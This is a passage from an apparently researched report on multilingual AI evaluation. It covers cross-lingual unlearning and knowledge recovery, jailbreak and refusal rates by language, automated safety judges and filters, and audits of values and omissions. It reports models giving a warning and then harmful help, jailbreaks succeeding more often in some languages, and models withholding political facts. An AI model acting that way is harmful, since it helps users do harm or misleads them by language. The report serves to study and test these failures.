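Changing layer 2 removed the chemistry answers but ruined the model's German. Changing layer 30, near the output, had no effect. Layers 9 and 16 gave the best balance between removing the answers and preserving the model's language ability, and the effect extended to all four languages left out of the unlearning. Li and colleagues find such layers by measuring where sentences with the same meaning have the most similar internal representations across languages. These results fit the evidence that languages share concepts in the middle layers.

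The method was less successful in other models. Qwen2.5-7B still answered an average of 16% of the chemistry questions correctly. BLOOM, an older multilingual model, answered none correctly, but it got only 8% of the history and law questions right even with its chemistry knowledge intact, so there was little knowledge for the method to preserve.

### Whether anything is erased

A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. Li and colleagues checked for this in Llama with the logit lens, which reads a prediction from the middle layers. The probability of the correct English chemistry answer in those layers had fallen from 29% to 1.5%, and they conclude that the knowledge is really gone.

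I think this claim is too strong. The logit lens can miss information stored in a form unlike the model's output. The accuracy scores are also suspicious. The model got 12% of the English questions right before its extra training in chemistry, and 2% or less after unlearning. If it had lost only what it learned from that training, its score should have returned to about 12%. The lower score suggests that unlearning also disrupted the model's ability to respond to chemistry questions.

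Other evidence points to suppression. Xiang and colleagues found that DPO unlearning mostly changed the later layers, and that the model's internal activity did not return to what it had been before it learned the facts. They recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. They didn't test the layer-targeted method, so their results don't show whether it leaves as much knowledge behind. But a model that answers "I don't know" in every language has not necessarily lost the fact.

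Recovery matters most when the weights are public. If Solvak's address is in a model that people can only use through a company's website, suppressing the address and filtering the model's answers may protect her reasonably well. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't control what people do with it, and the only dependable protection is to keep the address out of the training text.

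### Everywhere, or in one language only

Whether forgetting should spread to other languages depends on the request. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (September 2026) separated two goals that earlier tests had combined. One is to remove a fact in all languages, as Solvak wants. The other is to suppress it in one language and keep it available in the rest.

Their benchmark covers ten languages and pairs each fact to be forgotten with a similar one to be kept. For example, a model might have to forget details of Hurricane Helene but keep the same kinds of details about Hurricane Milton, another Atlantic storm of 2024. Each question has four wordings, so a model can't pass just by failing on one phrasing.

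Shao and colleagues tested six methods for removing facts from Llama 3.1 8B. The methods didn't fully remove facts across all languages when they were meant to, and attempts to make the model forget something in only one language also caused forgetting in others. The models could score almost as well as before on a general multilingual test even after losing many of the paired facts they were supposed to keep. A good general score therefore doesn't show that removing Solvak's address has left the facts about her colleagues intact.

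The researchers present suppression in one language as a stress test of control, and do not claim that it deletes anything. It is also a poor way to meet a legal request. Suppressing a fact in German to comply with a German court order would also affect German speakers in Austria and Switzerland, but someone in Hamburg could still get the fact by asking in Turkish. If a restriction applies to a country, the service should apply it by the user's location.

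### What a claim of removal should document

A developer who tells Solvak that her address is gone should be able to show what the model answered before the change. If the model never gave the address in Turkish, its failure to give it afterward isn't evidence that the removal worked in Turkish. The developer should also record the exact model version and whether they changed the weights, added an instruction or filtered the answers. The record should list the languages used for the removal separately from those used only for testing.

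For each language, the record should give the number of questions, their wordings and the spellings of the name. Some questions should ask for the answer in a different language. Grading must be based on meaning, and someone who reads the language should check a sample. Repeated attempts matter because one success reveals an address. If each answer has a 1% chance of containing it, a person who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it. Results for pairs of languages should accompany the averages, to show whether facts missing in one language are still available in another.

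The developer also needs to test for damage from the removal and report scores from before and after it, both on similar facts about other people and on general ability in every supported language. When the facts were added in a controlled experiment, the best comparison is a model that never learned them. Shao and colleagues include such a model for facts that should disappear everywhere. There is usually no such model for a real address, and the developer should note this in the record.

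Finally, the record should state whether anyone tried to recover the information and how much they recovered. Shengyuan Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a little further training on loosely related text could bring back what a model had apparently unlearned, so the developer should repeat the tests after every update. Without a recovery test, the developer can tell Solvak that this version did not give the address in the languages and wordings tested, but not that the address is gone from the model.

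## Testing whether safety behaviour holds in every language

A model taught to withhold Mira Solvak's address in German may still give it in Turkish. Other refusals can also vary by language. If someone asks for help getting into a neighbor's email account, the model might refuse in English, give a warning and then help in Malay, and answer a different question in Telugu. A developer who tests only in English would miss the Malay and Telugu responses.

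### Why refusals may not carry over

Models learn to refuse mainly in post-training, and in most languages they have to apply what they learned from English examples. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single pattern of internal activity largely controls refusal in many chat models, and Xinpeng Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this pattern works across languages. A model may therefore not need to learn refusal separately in a language such as Swahili.

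But the model still has to recognize the Swahili request as harmful. That is harder when the model is weaker in the language, or when the request uses slang that never appeared in its safety training. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues (2024) found that safety training often improved behavior more in high-resource than in low-resource languages.

### When a misunderstanding looks safe

A model that can't understand a harmful request usually can't help with it either. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which some Telugu answers were so hard to read that graders could mark them as safe, even though the model hadn't refused any requests.

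Testers should report misunderstood requests separately, because including them in the failure rate can make a model look safer in a language it understands poorly. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Swahili. In English it refuses 88 and helps with 12. In Swahili it refuses 60, helps with 10 and misunderstands 30. Its failure rate is 12% in English and 10% in Swahili, so it looks safer in Swahili. But its failure rate is 14% among the 70 Swahili requests it understands. If the next version understands all 100 and its safety training hasn't improved, the number of harmful answers in Swahili will probably rise.

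### Setting up the test

The developer starts with the harms that the product's rules forbid and the languages its users write in. The test also needs harmless requests that sound like harmful ones, such as asking how to protect an email account from intruders, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Native speakers should then adapt the prompts, because a literal translation can change what a prompt tests. In Vij and colleagues' test, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had native speakers rate 945 translations from MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful prompts. The raters found noticeable or serious problems in 106 (11%). In one Bengali prompt, illegal drugs had become medicine. If a model answers the harmless version,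 testers may count that as a safety failure.

Laws also differ between countries. The reviewer of the Cantonese answers judged them by the situation of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where T.S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright, so a prompt about copying one of his poems no longer tested whether the model respects copyright.

Prompts written from scratch in each language avoid these problems but, like locally written knowledge questions, don't allow a fair comparison between languages. A developer can use adapted prompts to compare each language with English and add a smaller set written locally.

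Graders should record whether the model refused and, separately, whether its answer would help someone do harm, because a model may answer safely without refusing, such as by suggesting contacting the police, or begin with "I can't help with that" and then give instructions. Graders also need labels for cases where the model misunderstood the request or answered in the wrong language.

Because each prompt has an English counterpart, the developer can compare the results in pairs. If $b$ of $n$ prompts got a safe answer only in English and $c$ only in Swahili, the difference and its approximate margin of error are

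$$\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If 45 of 300 prompts get a safe answer only in English and 15 get one only in Swahili, the rate of safe answers is 10 percentage points lower in Swahili, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

### The joint exercise in ten languages

Vij and colleagues' report describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes and similar offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the main tests. The Japanese team says the exercise took place in the months before February 2025, although the full report dates from January 2026. The two models tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, are long out of date, so the patterns and the lessons about method matter more than the scores.

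The full test had 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its rules). The institutes translated the prompts from English into nine languages, producing more than 6,000 translations. They used both people and translation programs, and native speakers checked the results. An automated judge and human graders assessed whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

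On average, people judged 85.1% of answers acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other. The report doesn't identify which model got which score. Most languages scored slightly below English, including well-resourced ones such as Japanese and Mandarin, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest, and protection of intellectual property was generally the strongest. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

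The table shows the main result for each language and how often the judge's labels differed from those of the human graders.

| Language | Main result | Judge differed from people |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | Unacceptable answers about as frequent as in English | 5% or less |
| Farsi | Mostly acceptable, but less firm than in English | 8.9% |
| French | About 1 point from English overall, but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking | 8.3% |
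| Japanese | Jailbreaking succeeded in 64% and 33% of attempts, against 26% and 23% in English | 18.9% |
| Kiswahili (Swahili) | Gap of up to 31 points between the two models | 5% or less |
| Korean | Jailbreaking succeeded only in Korean in 98 cases and only in English in 29 | 6.7% |
| Malay | Weaker than English, with warnings followed by harmful help | 5% or less |
| Mandarin | Weaker than English, with 65% and 67% acceptable on jailbreaking | 10.6% |
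| Telugu | Inconsistent, with many irrelevant or unreadable answers | 15.0% |

Ranking the languages from this table would be a mistake. The Farsi and Cantonese prompts included no jailbreaking attempts, the category that lowered the scores in Japanese and Korean. Most results also come from a single run, and some languages had only one grader.

The models often answered in a different language from the prompt. One model gave more than 75% of its answers to Telugu prompts in English, and one answered 62% of a set of Japanese prompts in English. Neither model usually answered Cantonese prompts entirely in Cantonese. The scores for these languages therefore partly measure how safe the models' English answers were. The Malay graders suggested that each prompt include a sentence asking for an answer in Malay. This would make the comparison cleaner, but a developer should also run the prompts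 without that sentence, because most users wouldn't include it.

Some answers passed the test but were still worse than their English versions. When asked about denying girls an education, a model condemned the idea in English, but in Farsi it said that girls could benefit from schooling and disagreed only mildly. When asked how to deal with a neighbor who was making unlicensed guns, the model advised users in English to keep away and report it, but in Farsi to talk to the neighbor. The Farsi grader thought politeness norms might explain some of the indirect refusals, but those norms don't explain advice that could put the user in danger.

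### What the automated judge missed

Human graders found 81 unacceptable answers among one model's 400 answers to a set of Japanese prompts, and the judge flagged only 41 of them (51%). For the other model, the graders found 30 and the judge flagged 11 of them (37%). Using the judge alone would have given failure rates of 10% and 3% instead of 20% and 8%. Because the judge caught a different share of each model's unacceptable answers, a single correction for its errors wouldn't suit both.

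The judge never flagged a Japanese answer that the human graders accepted, but the graders could see its verdicts, which may have influenced their own. The Japanese team recommends hiding both the verdicts and the names of the models from graders.

Across languages, the judge most often failed on answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In Farsi, it also missed refusals that came in the middle of an answer. It judged a Farsi ballad about a man defending his town with illegal ammunition more harshly than an English ballad with the same plot. The hero had an Afghan name in the Farsi ballad and a Western name in the English one, so either the name or the language may have affected the verdict.

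Vij and colleagues recommend testing several judges, with instructions in different languages and wordings, and sending borderline cases to people. They also recommend clearer rules for graders, more than two possible labels, cross-checks between graders, and repeated runs. They advise developers to add material written in each supported language to both training and testing.

### Separating the causes of an unsafe answer

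A model may fail a safety prompt in Swahili because it is weak on safety in general, because the prompt is hard to handle in any language, or because of a problem specific to that prompt in Swahili. A failure rate doesn't distinguish these causes. Zhang and colleagues separated them with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time.

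They tested 16 commercial models, mostly small and fast ones, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Most ran with several settings for how randomly they choose tokens, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 harmful prompts ten times in ten languages, for a total of about 1.9 million answers. An automated judge, GPT-5.2, graded them. The probability of a safe answer from configuration $j$ to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

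$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The model's general robustness is $\theta_j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it if the model is unusually strong or weak in language $L$. The prompt's difficulty in English is $\beta_i$, the extra difficulty of the language as a whole is $\gamma_L$, and the gap specific to that prompt in that language is $\tau_{iL}$. The constant $\alpha_i$ is larger for prompts that distinguish sharply between safer and less safe models.

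Suppose a model has a robustness of 2, a prompt has a difficulty of 0, $\alpha_i$ is 1 and there is no adjustment for the model's language. In English, the model answers safely 88% of the time. If Swahili adds a general difficulty of 0.5, the rate falls to 82%. If the prompt also has a specific gap of 1.5 in Swahili, the rate falls to 50%.

The values are estimated from all the answers together. If most models do worse on most prompts in Swahili, the language's difficulty value rises. If most models handle a prompt well in English but do worse on it in Swahili than on other Swahili prompts, that prompt has a specific gap. To separate the two values, Zhang and colleagues used 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages as fixed points and assumed that most specific gaps were close to zero.

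Developers can use the specific gaps to decide which prompts to examine first. The largest gaps were for a badly translated question about stealing a car, but overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers.

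The list of largest gaps is only a rough guide, because many entries depend on the reference language. When the researchers replaced English with another language, the average overlap between two top-100 lists was equivalent to about 55 shared entries, far more than chance would produce.

### Models that did worse in English

Studies from 2023 found that models gave more unsafe answers in low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern for some models, such as GPT models, which often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most in English, including all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Across all its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

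Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. An automated check found that Grok had failed to understand about 4% of prompts in Javanese and less than 2% in Swahili. Removing these cases changed no language's failure rate by more than a percentage point. But the check counted any engagement with the prompt's content as understanding, so it could have missed subtler misreadings.

Some of the 22 configurations are versions of the same model. When only one configuration of each model was counted, 6 of the 16 models did worst in English. On XSafety, another set of harmful prompts, 22 of 53 configurations also did worst in English, but they weren't the same 22: they included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. Whether a model does worse in English therefore seems to depend partly on the test. Zhang and colleagues don't know the cause, and their results don't show that low-resource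 languages are safer in general.

In the low-resource languages Javanese and Swahili, 44% and 34% of prompts had a specific gap larger than the language's general effect, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models' answers to the same prompt also varied more between runs in low-resource languages, so a single run is least reliable there.

Measured failure rates also depend on the judge. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, the failure rate of one GPT-4o-mini configuration rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. A difference of two or three percentage points between published failure rates may therefore come from the judges rather than the models.

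### Results in system cards

Newer models refuse far more reliably than those in the joint exercise, at least in major languages. According to an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 8*, the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of rule-breaking requests, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. It refused only 0.06% of harmless requests, so the high rate wasn't a result of refusing everything.

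All seven languages have a lot of digital text, so the result is weak evidence about how the model behaves in languages with less, such as Telugu or Yoruba. The model also did worse on requests about illegal and controlled substances than it did overall, failing on more than a quarter of them.

Results can also get worse between versions. Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

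### Local rules and African languages

Many services also use a safety filter, a separate model that checks an assistant's answers before the user sees them. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as safety filters in ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. They started with questions from a project in which 155 experts from six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote difficult questions for AI systems.

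GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for a suitable answer. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate put the rules and conversations into the local languages. The topics are therefore local, but most of the text is model-written and machine-translated. Native speakers checked 20 translations in each of four languages, which helped the researchers set a minimum quality score. They excluded Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, because its translations fell below that score. Only 39 test items remained in Nyanja, so the results are least informative for the languages with the worst translations.

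The table gives F1 scores for five of the models. F1 combines the share of violations that a filter catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Model | All in English | Local conversation, English rules | All in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
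| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

When everything was in the local language, CultureGuard, a multilingual filter, did no better than a filter that flags every conversation, which gets an F1 score of about 67 if half the conversations break the rules. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did much worse than the smaller one, so a bigger filter isn't necessarily safer.

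Most models did better when the rules were left in English, but a few, such as the filter DynaGuard, improved with translated rules, so developers should try both.

A filter's score doesn't show how often the assistant would give a harmful answer. *AfriGuard* (2026), a paper on refusals in African languages, cites TukaBench (Victor Akinode and colleagues, 2026), which tests resistance to jailbreaking. Such tests can complement *UbuntuGuard*, because a service needs both a safe assistant and a filter that catches its mistakes.

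### The New Delhi commitment

In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the Indian government announced two voluntary commitments for AI companies. One concerns publishing anonymized data on how people use AI. The other is to strengthen multilingual evaluation so that AI works across languages, cultures and real situations (The Statesman, *'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, 2026). The Statesman says that participating nations agreed to the commitments, while Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) says that leading AI companies endorsed them, a difference that matters to anyone who wants to hold a particular company to them.

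The joint exercise and *UbuntuGuard* both predate the summit, so neither resulted from it. The Mythos Preview card came afterward and includes Hindi, but its standard safety tests had the same scope as those for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, so the card is weak evidence that the commitment changed anything. A card that added languages such as Telugu or Swahili, and gave the number of prompts and the failure rate for each, would be much stronger evidence.

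## Auditing values and viewpoints across languages

An assistant can refuse the same harmful requests in Hindi and Russian and still treat the two users differently. Suppose both ask for feedback on a plan to open a café. The Hindi speaker might get praise for the idea and a gentle suggestion to revisit the budget, while the Russian speaker is told that the money will run out by May. Neither answer breaks a safety rule or contains a false statement, so to find such differences, a developer has to examine what the answers emphasize, recommend and leave out.

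### Surveys, requests for advice and actual conversations

The quickest way to audit a model's values is to ask it survey questions. Most of these audits use the World Values Survey, which has asked people in about 100 countries about subjects such as religion, divorce and democracy since 1981. A tester can repeat each question in each language being tested and compare the model's answers with those of real populations. But a model's rating of divorce from 1 to 10 may not predict what it tells someone whose marriage is failing, and few users ask for such ratings.

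An advice audit uses realistic requests, such as the one about the café. Because the request is the same in each language, the tester can compare the model's recommendations. The tester still has to invent the requests, and someone has to grade long answers in every language.

Analyzing real conversations shows what answers users received. But Hindi and Russian speakers ask about different things, so the analyst has to separate differences in the model's behavior from differences in the questions. Usually only the company that runs the assistant has the conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

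### Claude in 20 languages

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* compared 309,815 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in May. Each involved a subjective task, such as advice on whether to take a new job. The sample had about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language, covering three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the site's 20 most common languages.

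The researchers started with 3,307 values that Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) had found in earlier conversations with Claude, in *Values in the Wild*. A "value" here is a consideration that an answer states or demonstrates, such as transparency, and the term doesn't imply that the model holds it as a person would. The researchers grouped similar values by hand, which left 339. A Claude model then marked each of these as present or absent in each conversation.

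Values such as warmth, encouragement and positivity often appear together, in answers that less often show rigor and accuracy. The researchers used a statistical method to place every conversation on four axes based on such patterns. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that a language wouldn't look warm merely because its speakers asked for comfort more often.

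The table shows which languages were furthest toward each end of an axis.

| Axis | Furthest toward the first | Furthest toward the second |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Candor or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |

Claude's responses differed most between languages in warmth and rigor, and in candor (being open about errors and uncertainty) and execution (producing a polished, confident result). In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite, used more humor and affirmed the user's ideas more often. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

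The article's text gives the direction of each language's lean but not its size. The sizes it gives for models provide a sense of scale. Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.17 standard deviations toward warmth, and Opus 4.6 leaned 0.10 toward rigor. If positions follow a bell curve, a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation would be warmer than a random Opus 4.6 conversation about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same. Anthropic calls the differences between models small relative to those between conversations. With about 15,500 conversations per language, the margin of error for a language's average is less than 0.02 standard deviations, so the method can detect differences that no single user would notice.

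### What the labels and controls leave out

The four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the adjustments, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Most of the differences in the 339 labels therefore don't show up on any of the axes. Claude could, for example, put more weight on family duty in one language than in another without changing that language's position much. The 15% figure doesn't measure how much of Claude's behavior language explains.

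Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned the labels. If it labels ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, it will rate Hindi answers as warmer than a Hindi speaker would. Anthropic checked for this by translating 800 conversations into eight languages, since a conversation should get the same labels in every translation. But a translated English conversation may not contain the polite forms that Claude uses when it writes in Hindi, and Anthropic doesn't rule out remaining errors. In the earlier study, human reviewers confirmed the extracted values 98.8% of the time, but that check doesn't measure how many values the program missed.

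Adjusting for the user's own values also affects what the study measures. If Hindi speakers write more warmly and Claude responds in kind, the adjustment removes that part of the difference, even though Hindi speakers experience it. The results therefore describe how Claude responds to similar requests, and the difference users experience could be larger or smaller.

The Decoder also points out that the ends of two axes aren't true opposites, because one conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution. Responses in a given language can therefore lean toward execution without being less candid.

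### Comparisons with the World Values Survey

Anthropic's axes describe manner more than opinion. To find out whether a model takes different positions in different languages, researchers have mostly used surveys.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For each country they used the languages in which its people had taken the survey, and they asked every question ten times. They measured the distance between two countries as

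$$d(A,B)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two countries' average ratings on question $i$, and $n$ is the number of questions. Suppose people in one country rate divorce at 8 and bribery at 2, and people in another rate them at 3 and 2. The distance is 3.5. If the model gives 7 and 1 in the first country's language and 5 and 1 in the second's, the distance between its answers is only 1.4.

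GPT-4o-mini's answers varied between languages, but they differed less between Western, rich, democratic countries and the rest of the world than people's survey answers did. Its ratings of tax cheating and bribery were almost equally negative in every language, and its ratings of subjects such as abortion and divorce clustered in the range typical of Western countries. On political violence, however, the model's ratings varied more between countries than people's did. The method causes some of the overall narrowing, because the model's Spanish answers stand for both Spain and Mexico, whose survey answers differ.

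A model can answer differently in Arabic and English without representing the views of Arabic speakers. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, which covers Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. A model's ability in a language didn't ensure that its answers matched local opinion.

Newer models still rate some topics differently depending on the language. In an informal test in four languages in March 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated how important and positive various topics are for society, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion were generally lower in Arabic than in other languages, and their scores for religion were generally higher. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality changed much less. Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi and in no other language, which average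 scores alone would not have shown.

When The Argument, an American magazine, asked models 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, the answers were mostly secular and liberal in all six languages tested. The two results are compatible, because a model's score can fall by several points in Arabic while its answers remain more liberal than those of most Arabic speakers.

A model's position also doesn't follow simply from the country where it was built. According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, The Economist placed 25 models on the survey's map of values. Most were on the side that emphasizes self-expression over basic needs, but they were far apart. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were close together.

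### The same values in advice

A survey answer matters more if the model's advice agrees with it. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on 55 World Values Survey questions and turned each into a request for advice. For example, the model had to advise a father whose 19-year-old son had just told him he was gay, rather than rate homosexuality.

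In the survey version, Claude's answers were most like those of people in Germany (correlation 0.86) and least like those of people in Libya (0.28). The United States ranked 14th. On 31 of 47 questions, Claude's answer was outside the range of the 90 countries' averages, and Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions no human population holds.

That conclusion needs some care because it compares one respondent with averages. Claude gave homosexuality a 10, and the highest national average was 9.02, but a great many people in that country must also have answered 10. The question about having drug addicts as neighbors allowed only two answers, 1 and 2. National averages ranged from 1.01 to 1.64, so either answer would have put Claude outside the range. Its answer on income equality is stronger evidence, because it chose 2 on a ten-point scale where national averages ranged from 4.37 to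 9.37.

For the advice version, Pourdavood added a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt", naming one of 12 countries. Sonnet 4 itself then placed the advice on the original survey scale. The country made no difference in 75% of cases. When the advice changed, it moved toward the country's own values 60% of the time. Each request ran only once per country, so some of the changes may be due to chance. Only 3.5% of Claude's replies included a statement that the answer depended on the user's own culture or values, while 61% presented several views and leaned toward one.

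When the survey did not include an instruction to choose the option that best represented Claude's view, refusals rose from 15% to 44%, but the remaining answers were almost the same. An auditor should therefore report refusals separately, because Claude may otherwise appear to have different values in a language where it refuses more often.

### Politically sensitive questions

On political subjects, a refusal or an omission can matter more than an opinion. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese and English. DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their answers were shorter and more often inaccurate. These models were more restrictive than the others even when asked in English.

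The same model can still respond differently depending on the language of the request. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a test in which a developer who posts as xlr8harder asked models to write 50 texts critical of the Chinese government. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B complied with most of the requests in English but only about half in Chinese. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an American model, also complied less often in Chinese.

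Sander Noels and colleagues (2025) looked for omissions as well as refusals. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia to describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Every group of models withheld some information, mostly in ways that suited the developer's home audience. A model usually either refused or left things out, and rarely did both, so a test that counts only refusals would miss much of the withheld information.

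To measure omission, an auditor can use independent sources to list about ten facts that a good account of an event should contain, then count how many appear in each language's answer. Suppose the English answer contains nine and the Chinese answer five. The auditor should ask in Chinese about each missing fact. If the model supplies three of them, it could recall those three but left them out. If it gets another wrong, it may not know that fact in Chinese. The original answers should also be of similar length, since a shorter one has less room for facts.

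An omission may also come from a company's app rather than the model, because the app may use a separate filter to delete an answer after the model has written it. If the weights are public, the auditor can run the model without the app and see whether the answer appears.

### Finding the cause

A model's answers may differ between languages because of how the question was translated. The word used for "justifiable" can sound closer to "legal" in one language and "forgivable" in another. The best defense is to use human-translated questions and try several wordings. Labat, Ollion and Yvon did this in *Polyglots or Multitudes?* with European survey questions in eight languages. Answers to some questions still differed between languages, so bad translation can't explain every difference.

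The training text is another possible cause. Chinese web pages about the 1989 protests in Beijing are subject to censorship, and a model that predicts Chinese text well will learn to omit what those pages tend to omit. xlr8harder suspected that this explained the American model's behavior. A developer who has the model from before post-training can give it the opening of a text in each language and compare the continuations. Any difference at that stage must come from the training text or the tokenizer.

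If a difference appears only after post-training, the examples and rewards are the more likely cause. Anthropic suggests training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, but says it doesn't know what caused the differences it measured. Weaker knowledge could also contribute, since a model that recalls fewer facts in Hindi has fewer details to correct.

Finally, the model may treat the language as a clue to who the user is. To test this, the auditor can vary the language and the stated country separately. Suppose a model rates the café plan out of ten:

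| | User in Canada | User in India |
|---|---|---|
| Request in English | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Request in Hindi | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Here the language adds 0.9 points and the country only 0.1, so the model isn't just adjusting to Indian business conditions. The plan should use the same currency and costs throughout. The test can't remove the guess completely, because someone who writes in Hindi from Canada probably has ties to India. Pourdavood's results suggest that a stated country alone has little effect on Claude's positions, but he didn't vary the language.

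### Whether the answers should differ

People who want an assistant to have the same character for everyone argue that it shouldn't be franker with a Russian speaker than with a Hindi speaker, and that equality and personal freedom matter as much in Dhaka as in Stockholm. People who want local adaptation reply that no assistant is neutral. They argue that a single standard mostly exports the values of the company that wrote it, and may produce advice of little use where the user lives.

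Part of this dispute is about facts. If the father who asks about his gay son lives in a country where the son could go to prison, both sides can agree that the answer should mention the risk. It should do so whichever language the father uses. As with the question about tipping, language is a poor guide to location, so the assistant should use the location the user gives or ask for it.

They still disagree about whether the assistant should also lean toward accepting the son in every country. Vicario and colleagues distinguish questions with a verifiable answer, where consistency across languages is a sign of reliability, from moral questions, where consistency may erase real differences between societies. An audit can show which policy a model follows and whether its developer chose that policy or got it by accident, but it can't settle which moral answer is right. Anthropic says that it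 didn't deliberately choose the variation it found and doesn't yet know how much of it is desirable.

### One business plan in Hindi and Russian

As an example of what might go wrong, Anthropic suggests that two people who ask Claude for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, could come away with different impressions of its quality. Anthropic measured the values in Claude's answers but not their effect on users, so this prediction is untested.

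The café plan makes this easy to test. The auditor includes a serious flaw, such as savings that cover four months of losses when the owner expects nine. Graders then record whether each answer identifies the flaw, how prominently it does so, and whether it advises going ahead. Under a policy of uniform behavior, these results should be the same in both languages, because the Hindi speaker has just as much money to lose.

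A supporter of local adaptation could accept that and still object to identical wording. Hindi readers may take a mild phrase as a clear warning, so a literal translation of the Russian criticism would seem harsher to them than the original does to Russian readers. The auditor can check this by showing each answer to about 100 native speakers of its language and asking how likely the café is to survive its first year. If the two groups give similar estimates, the difference in tone has done no harm. If the Hindi readers are much more optimistic, the warm tone has obscured the warning, and the developer should correct this even if the answer sounds polite. Because the groups may differ in their general optimism about small businesses, each should also rate a neutral summary of the plan for comparison.

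### The death toll in Nanjing

In December 1937 the Japanese army captured Nanjing, then the capital of China, and killed large numbers of prisoners and civilians. China's official figure is 300,000 dead. Japan's government accepts that its troops killed noncombatants but says the number is hard to determine, and historians' estimates vary widely. Chinese speakers usually call the event the Nanjing Massacre, while Japanese speakers often call it the Nanjing Incident.

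A model that learned from both countries' texts could easily give a different number in each language. Daniel Kazenwadel and Christoph Steinert found this effect for more recent conflicts when they asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, how many people had died in particular airstrikes. Its estimates were roughly 30% lower in the attacker's language than in the targeted group's language. Bryan Li and colleagues (2024) found similar differences on territorial disputes. For example, a model may assign the Spratly Islands to China when asked in Chinese and to the Philippines when asked in Tagalog.

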